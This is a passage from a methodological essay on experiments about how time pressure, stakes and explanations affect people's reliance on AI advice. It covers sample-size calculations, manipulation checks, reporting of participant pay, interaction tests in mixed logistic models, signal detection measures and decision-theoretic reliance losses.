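Assigning each person to one combination of pressure and display creates 16 groups, so the study needs 1,600 people to put 100 in each. If everyone instead worked under all four kinds of pressure in turn, the study would need only four groups, one for each display. Comparing people with themselves also removes much of the variation between them. If people's scores under any two kinds of pressure have a correlation of 0.5, 50 people per display would give the same precision as 100 in each of the 16 groups. The study would then need 200 people instead of 1,600, though each would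 do four times as many puzzles in the second round.

Carryover from one kind of pressure to the next probably explains why the timer's effect on overreliance in the original alien puzzles shrank from 18 points to 5 when the timer alternated. The number of people needed to detect an effect rises with the square of how much it shrinks, so an effect 3.6 times smaller needs about 13 times as many people. That much carryover would more than cancel the eightfold saving in participants.

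Separate groups are therefore worth the money. If the budget can't cover them, it is better to drop the two higher-stakes conditions and study the time limit properly. If the no-advice groups are half size, that design needs 700 people, the equivalent of seven full groups.

### Checking that the conditions worked

If an explanation has the same effect with and without higher stakes, the stakes may not matter, or participants may not have felt them. A manipulation check helps distinguish these possibilities by measuring whether participants felt the stakes. Johnson asked people to rate the task's importance on a five-point scale. The median answer was 5 in both groups, so the scale left no room for higher ratings when the stakes were raised. But the higher-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI, which suggests that the stakes did affect them.

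A question about felt pressure on a seven-point scale, like the one in the experiment with the cash bonus and the camera, allows more variation in the answers. Participants should answer it after the first few puzzles of the second round, because accepting advice may relieve the pressure by the end. Separate questions about pressure from money and from time would show whether each condition raised the kind of pressure it was meant to. If people given a placebo explanation feel more hurried than people given only a prediction, the likely reason is that the explanation takes time to read.

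Checking that people read the explanation is harder. Asking how satisfying they found it is not a reliable check. In Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, 189 people learned to choose the best age to claim a US pension. Those who practised with real explanations made smaller errors in a later test than those who practised with placebos, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. A better check is a surprise question after the last puzzle, such as which symptom the text mentioned. For the placebo, researchers can ask which of two sentences appeared.

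Hiding the explanation text behind a button would record who opened it, but it would also change the display by making people decide whether to look. Tracking eye movements in a small laboratory group is less intrusive.

The experimenter shouldn't exclude people who fail these checks. A time limit may well stop people reading, and removing those who didn't read would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Any screening should happen before random assignment. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, for example, screened people with practice puzzles, which 75 of 403 failed. People can still quit once they learn about a penalty or time limit, so the experimenter should report how many people dropped out of each group.

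### Professionals, penalties and reporting pay

A study can recruit enough online workers to fill 16 groups, but nurses or pathologists may respond differently. Haduong and Smith note that expertise can buffer people against stress and change how they look for information. A $10 pot would also matter little to a pathologist, who might care more about a colleague seeing the result. Few professionals have time to take part, and the pathology experiment had only 28 participants.

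A realistic plan is to run the full design with the public, then repeat its most informative part with professionals, using cases from their own work. That part has four conditions, which combine real or placebo explanations with the presence or absence of a time limit. Because few professionals would be available, each would have to complete all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to reduce carryover.

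Researchers often don't make clear in their papers how they paid participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, all with online workers and most published before 2024. In 47, researchers paid both a base amount and a bonus, and in five they mentioned only a bonus. The review counts another 41 with base pay alone, but its totals imply 36. Eight papers didn't mention pay. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

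Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers decide what the payment is for, set a fair base, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how it may have shaped the findings. Their reporting template asks for the hourly base rate and the reason for it, the average and median final pay, the largest possible bonus, and the formula linking performance to pay. In a study of pressure and explanations, these figures describe one of the two factors, so omitting them would be like omitting a description of the explanation. I would add the cost of one wrong answer in each condition and the average amount left in the pot.

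Kaur and colleagues consider, in one of their worked examples, paying participants extra for right answers when the AI is wrong. They decide against it because the study is meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the extra pay would influence that reliance. The same reasoning applies here, so people should earn money for right final answers and not for overruling the AI.

The review also warns against punitive penalties and very large bonuses, which can put participants under undue strain. Deducting penalties from a pot of money provided on top of a fair wage limits the harm. But people in the timed groups will probably lose more through no fault of their own. With a 50-cent penalty, a drop in accuracy from 75% to 60% costs $1.50.

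Johnson avoided this unfairness by paying everyone the full £4.50. He told participants about the deception afterwards and asked them to confirm their consent. This is kind to participants, but online workers who join many experiments may stop believing in penalties. It seems better to tell people at the start that chance decides their working conditions and that pay may differ, and then to pay exactly what was promised. A question about the payment rules before the first puzzle would check that they understand what a wrong answer costs.

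## How to measure and test the interaction

Suppose higher stakes lower acceptance of wrong AI advice by 12 percentage points among people who see an explanation and by 5 points among people who don't. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The first effect is statistically significant (p = .016) and the second is not (p = .32), so it is tempting to conclude that stakes only work with an explanation. But the interaction is the difference between the two effects, and that needs its own test:

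difference = −12 − (−5) = −7 points

standard error = √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The difference is about one standard error from zero (p ≈ .32). Its 95% interval runs from −21 to +7 points, so the explanation might make stakes much more effective or somewhat less effective.

Gelman and Stern state the general point in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). It applies even when the two p-values are far apart. In a later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of .005 and .2, which most readers would take as strong evidence and no evidence. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

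A set of experiments on stakes and AI advice shows why the test matters. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people hard questions about details in films, which they could decline to answer. The AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In Study 4, with 853 people, half saw this advice automatically, and half had money at stake. The table shows how often people said they didn't know:

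| | No stakes | Stakes | Effect of stakes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 35% | 39% | +4.8 points | .24 |
| AI advice | 1% | 7% | +6.0 points | < .001 |

Higher stakes had a significant effect only on people with AI advice, but the effects with and without advice differed by just 1.2 points (SE = 4.3, p = .78). In Study 3, the p-values for the share of right answers followed a similar pattern, but the interaction was significant. Higher stakes raised that share by 5.5 points with AI advice (p = .002) and lowered it by 0.9 points without (p = .70), a difference of 6.3 points (p = .026). So an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other whether or not there is good evidence of an interaction. These experiments varied the advice and not its explanation, but the same test applies to explanations.

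### A model of single decisions

To test an interaction directly, researchers can fit one model to all the data, with both factors and their product. The most useful version for reliance is a mixed logistic model of single decisions. Take the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and let *p* be the probability that the person switches to the advice. Then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*P* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃(*P* × *E*) + *u* + *v*

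*P* is 1 under high pressure and 0 otherwise, and *E* is 1 when there is an explanation and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log-odds of accepting the advice. As an invented example, suppose pressure lowers a typical person's rate of accepting wrong advice from 60% to 50% without an explanation, and from 20% to 14% with one.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | Log-odds at low pressure without an explanation | 0.41 |
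| *b*₁ | Effect of pressure without an explanation | −0.41 |
| *b*₂ | Effect of the explanation at low pressure | −1.79 |
| *b*₃ | How much the explanation changes the effect of pressure | −0.02 |
| *u* | How much readier this person is than others to accept wrong advice | Varies by person |
| *v* | How much more tempting the wrong advice is on this item | Varies by item |

Testing the interaction means testing whether *b*₃, the coefficient on the interaction term, differs from zero. Haduong and Smith's models of the hotel reviews left out this term.

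The last two terms account for repeated decisions. One person may be gullible throughout, and one fake review may fool nearly everyone, so decisions by the same person or about the same review are not independent. If people work under both levels of pressure, the model should also let the effect of pressure vary between people. If all groups judge the same items, the model can let the effects of pressure and explanation vary between items, which matters for predicting what would happen with new ones.

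The usual alternative is to calculate RAIR and RSR for each person and analyse those ratios. This wastes information when people have few eligible cases. Someone who switches in one case out of one has a ratio of 1, and someone who switches in one out of five has a ratio of 0.2. Their average is 0.6, although they switched in only two cases out of six. A person with no eligible cases has no ratio. The logistic model analyses individual decisions, so people with more eligible cases have more influence on the estimate, and it can still include someone who contributed only one decision.

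In the 2025 hotel-review experiment, each person judged eight reviews under each kind of pressure, which left about two eligible cases for each ratio. With two cases, a ratio can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Haduong and Smith analysed the logarithms of these ratios, but zero has no logarithm, so they had to replace it with another value, and the choice of value probably mattered a great deal. Their models' residual standard deviation is about 2 log units, while ratios of 0.5 and 1 are only 0.7 log units apart, so most of the variation seems to come from the value that replaced the zeros.

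Their tables also list one coefficient for pressure and one for explanation, although each factor had three levels. That suggests a numeric code such as 0, 1 and 2, which would assume that going from no explanation to highlighted words has the same effect as going from highlighted words to generated text. Each kind of pressure and explanation needs its own coefficient. With three levels of each factor, this gives four interaction terms to estimate.

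### Percentage points or log-odds

In the invented example, pressure lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points without an explanation (60% to 50%) and by 6 with one (20% to 14%), an interaction of 4 percentage points. In log-odds, the two reductions are 0.41 and 0.43, which is almost no interaction. If *b*₃ were zero, the model would predict a fall from 20% to 14.3% with an explanation.

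The reverse can happen too. In Study 3 by Marcoccia and colleagues, higher stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 32% to 41% without AI advice and from 2% to 8% with it. The increases are similar in percentage points (p = .51 for the interaction), and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that stakes and AI advice acted largely independently. But higher stakes multiplied the odds of an "I don't know" answer by about 1.5 without advice and by more than 4 with it, so the two factors don't look independent on the log-odds scale. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on a rate near zero.

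The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit questions about consequences. If a hospital's AI gives 1,000 wrong recommendations, the pressure in the invented example prevents 100 errors without explanations and 60 with them. Patients are affected by the number of errors, not the odds. Percentage points also suit the cost-benefit account of the maze experiments, where the effect of a bonus is the share of people for whom it makes checking worthwhile.

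Log-odds are better for testing whether pressure shifts people's inclination to accept advice by the same amount from different starting rates. A rate of 20% can't fall by 30 percentage points, so a smaller drop may only reflect a low starting rate, as with the easy mazes.

The choice of scale can't remove every interaction. If an explanation helps at low pressure and harms at high pressure, its effects have opposite signs in both percentage points and log-odds. Claims that the effect reverses are therefore more robust than claims that an explanation helps "more" or "less" under pressure.

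A sensible practice is to fit the logistic model, use it to predict the rate in each of the four conditions, and report the interaction in percentage points with an interval. The predictions should average over people and items, because the coefficients describe a typical person on a typical item. Papers should also include the four raw percentages so readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

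### How many decisions a study needs

An interaction is harder to detect than the effect of either factor alone. Suppose each of the four combinations of pressure and explanation has *n* independent eligible decisions and a rate near 50%. Each rate then has a variance of 0.25/*n*. The interaction combines all four rates, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n*, and its standard error is 1/√*n*.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). This gives

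*n* = (2.8 ÷ size of the interaction)²

| Interaction | Independent decisions per combination |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 784 |
| 15 points | 349 |
| 20 points | 196 |

Detecting a 10-point average effect of pressure takes only 196 decisions per combination, because each side of the comparison includes half of all the decisions. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times that number, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes 16 times that number.

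By this standard, the existing experiments are small. The 2025 hotel-review experiment had about 200 eligible decisions of each kind per combination, enough to detect an interaction of about 20 points. The maze study with two bonuses had about 114 decisions with wrong advice per combination, enough to detect an interaction of 26 points. The 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis averaged 309 participants. An experiment of that size, with participants split into four groups and making four eligible decisions each, could detect an interaction of about 16 points. A non-significant interaction in a study of this size is therefore only weak evidence against a moderate one.

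These figures assume equal numbers of decisions in each combination and a test of the interaction in percentage points. They also assume rates near 50%, which require the largest sample. If all four rates were near 20%, about 500 decisions per combination would be enough to detect a 10-point interaction.

The assumption most likely to fail is independence. If each person makes *m* eligible decisions in one combination, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of

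1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

This factor can be large. In Study 3 by Marcoccia and colleagues, each group gave about 1,260 answers. If those answers had been independent, the standard error of the interaction in "I don't know" answers would have been about 2.1 points, but the paper reports 4.2. The 1,260 answers therefore gave only as much precision as about 315 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between answers from the same person. Declining to answer may be more of a personal habit than accepting wrong advice is, so the correlation could be lower in other studies.

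For the puzzles about sick aliens, the proposed design gives each person 3.75 eligible cases for RSR. With 100 people per group and a correlation of 0.2, the 375 decisions in each group provide as much information as about 242 independent decisions, and the smallest detectable interaction in RSR is about 18 points. To detect 10 points, the study would need about 324 people per group. With 1,600 people in total, four large groups would therefore be better than 16 small ones, unless a pilot suggests that the effects are very large.

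The same person can also work under both levels of pressure. Their general readiness to accept advice then cancels out of the comparison, and the factor becomes 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a 10-point interaction needs 627 decisions per combination instead of 784. This assumes that pressure affects everyone equally and that there is no carryover like that in the alien puzzles.

Adding participants can't fully make up for having few items. If the explanations happen to be especially clear for three of 20 puzzles, a thousand participants will estimate the interaction precisely for those 20 puzzles but poorly for puzzles in general. With unequal rates, several items and varying effects, it is safer to simulate the planned study a few thousand times and count how often the model detects the interaction than to rely on a formula.

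### Telling discernment from readiness to accept

People accept more wrong advice either because they have become worse at spotting it or because they have become more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less credible to the person, that correct advice seems more credible on average, and that the person accepts any advice whose credibility passes some threshold.

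Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) ≈ 1. Then

discernment: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower *c* means that they accept advice more readily. In this invented example, pressure raises acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points both with and without an explanation:

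| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, low pressure | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Prediction only, high pressure | 84% | 59% | 0.77 | −0.61 |
| Explanation, low pressure | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Explanation, high pressure | 80% | 49% | 0.87 | −0.41 |

A study that measured only overreliance would find no interaction in percentage points, because pressure raised acceptance of wrong advice by the same amount with and without an explanation. But people without an explanation also accepted more right advice under pressure, so their ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed (*d′* went from 0.78 to 0.77). People with an explanation accepted more wrong advice but no more right advice, and their *d′* fell from 1.37 to 0.87. The interaction in *d′* is (0.87 − 1.37) − (0.77 − 0.78) = −0.49.

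If the analysis covers only cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, *H* equals RAIR and *F* equals 1 − RSR. Including every decision would mix people's own skill at the task into the measures.

For the hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues used, these formulas give a low *d′* both without highlighted words (about 0.04) and with them (about 0.23). The threshold also fell, from 0.56 to 0.40, so highlighting seems to have made people slightly more discerning and slightly more willing to switch. But the gain in *d′* is only about 1.4 standard errors, even assuming that every decision was independent.

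The same analysis fits into a mixed model. Replace the log-odds with *z*, include decisions with both right and wrong advice, and add a variable *R* that is ½ when the advice is right and −½ when it is wrong:

*z*(probability of accepting) = −*c* + *d′* × *R*

Pressure and explanation can then change both *c* and *d′*. The product of *R*, pressure and explanation represents the interaction in discernment, and the product of pressure and explanation represents the interaction in readiness to accept. Fitting one model also avoids calculating *d′* separately for each person, which is impossible when someone accepts all or none of one kind of advice.

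The formulas assume that credibility varies as much across right advice as across wrong advice. If it doesn't, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discernment. Experimenters who collect confidence ratings can check the assumption by treating each level of confidence as a separate threshold.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance in payoffs, which, unlike signal detection, show how much is lost through a mistake. They compare people with an ideal user who has the same information (the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer). The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information and picks the better one.

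Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers, so that one of them is always right. The ideal user can sort the cases into three kinds:

| What the information suggests | Cases | AI right | Ideal choice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is probably right | 40 | 36 | Follow the AI | 36 |
| The AI is slightly more likely to be right | 30 | 18 | Follow the AI | 18 |
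| The person is probably right | 30 | 6 | Keep the first answer | 24 |

The ideal user gets 78 cases right. Always following the AI gets 60 right, and never following it gets 40. Guo and colleagues call the ideal user's score the rational benchmark and the score of the better fixed policy, here 60, the rational baseline. The gap of 18 cases is the most anyone could gain by deciding case by case whether to follow the AI.

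The appropriate level of reliance is the ideal user's, which is 70% of disagreements. Now suppose a real person follows the AI in 80% of them and gets 63 right. An ideal user who had to follow the AI in 80% of cases would add the 10 least harmful ones from the last row and get 72 right. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (78 − 72) ÷ 18 = 0.33

discrimination loss = (72 − 63) ÷ 18 = 0.50

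The first is the loss from following the AI too often, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Together they measure what Fok and Weld call strategy-graded reliance.

Guo and colleagues used the distinction to re-analyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school entrance test with AI advice. Explanations had not improved people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this did little harm to their results. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Better explanations for that task would need to show when the AI is likely to fail, and lowering people's overall trust would hardly help.

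In a re-analysis of an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's prediction straight away. Asking for a first answer may therefore correct how often people follow an AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

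An experimenter studying pressure and explanations would calculate both losses in each combination of the two, then test whether explanations change each loss by a different amount under pressure than without it (a difference in differences). The ideal user's score is a convenient benchmark because an explanation doesn't change it. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation only repackages information already in the case and the advice. A time limit doesn't change the benchmark either, provided people gave their first answers before the pressure began. If pressure had made the first answers worse, the baseline and benchmark would both change, and conditions with equal scores could have unequal losses.

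One weakness of the method for this purpose is that the ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every case is different. If the calculation treats each hotel review as unique, the ideal user effectively knows which reviews the AI got wrong, and no reader could learn that from the text. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, so that the ideal user knows only how often the AI is right within each group. They use the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

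Dividing by the possible gain also makes the losses unstable when that gain is small. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, the AI was so much better than people at judging hotel reviews that even an ideal user gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. In that experiment, a fall in discrimination loss from 2.0 to 1.0 would look large but might amount to one more right answer in a hundred.

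Guo and colleagues calculate an interval around the losses by repeatedly resampling the decisions and recalculating the losses. When the same people make repeated decisions, resampling whole participants would be better, because resampling single decisions treats them as independent and can make the interval too narrow.

### Which measures researchers use

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 underreliance. Measuring overreliance alone can't distinguish poor discernment from readiness to accept advice.

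Even the word "overreliance" covers several measures. For the person in the earlier example with 20 hotel reviews, three of them give very different results:

| Measure of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Share of right first answers abandoned for wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| Harmful switches as a share of all disagreements | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |

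Raees and Papangelis use the first measure when describing the older view of reliance and the third in their list of formulas. Comparing 60% from one study with 18% from another would be meaningless if the studies used different measures. The third measure also depends on how often people disagree with right advice, so pressure could change it without affecting how they treat wrong advice.

Five of the 22 experiments reported the share of correct final answers among cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This measure deserves more use. For the person above, it is 7 out of 11, or 64%. When RAIR and RSR have equal numbers of eligible cases, the measure is the average of the two. In that case, someone who follows the AI in a fixed fraction of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right, scores 50% whatever the fraction. The measure therefore reflects discernment, in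 percentage points, and it gives one right-or-wrong result per decision, as the logistic model requires.

Raees and Papangelis also recommend testing whether the same measures behave similarly on tasks of different difficulty, and tracking how reliance changes over time. Both matter under pressure, because people may check the advice at first and stop once they feel hurried. Adding each puzzle's position in the session to the model would show whether this happens.

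### What to preregister

With a choice of measure, scale, cases and model, a researcher who decides after seeing the data can usually find an interaction somewhere. The 16 groups in the alien study give nine separate products of pressure and display. Testing all nine at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time if the tests were independent and no interaction existed. A preregistration should therefore name one main test. For the part of the alien study that compares real and placebo explanations, it might look like this:

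| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | Benefit of a real explanation over a placebo, with a time limit minus without one |
| Predicted direction | Larger with the time limit |
| Cases | Puzzles where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both |
| Outcome | Right final answer |
| Model | Mixed logistic, with variation by person and puzzle |
| Scale | Percentage points, from the model's average predictions |
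| Smallest interaction worth detecting | 10 points |
| People | 241 in each of four groups |

Using both kinds of eligible case gives each person 7.5 decisions instead of 3.75, so 241 people per group are enough here. This sample size again assumes a correlation of 0.2, which should be checked in a pilot.

The preregistration should also state how the researchers will treat unanswered puzzles and people who drop out, which simpler model they will use if the full one can't be estimated, and how they will interpret a null result. With the planned numbers, the 95% interval will extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out an interaction of 10 points, but an estimate of 4 would be consistent with both no interaction and one of 10 points.

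Other tests can follow, labelled as exploratory. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on saying "I don't know", but they report that none of three studies supported it. They examined correct answers only as an exploratory question in Study 2, where stakes and AI advice did not interact (p = .58). The interaction for correct answers then appeared in Studies 3 and 4 (p = .026 and .011), so it is a good candidate for the main test of a new study.
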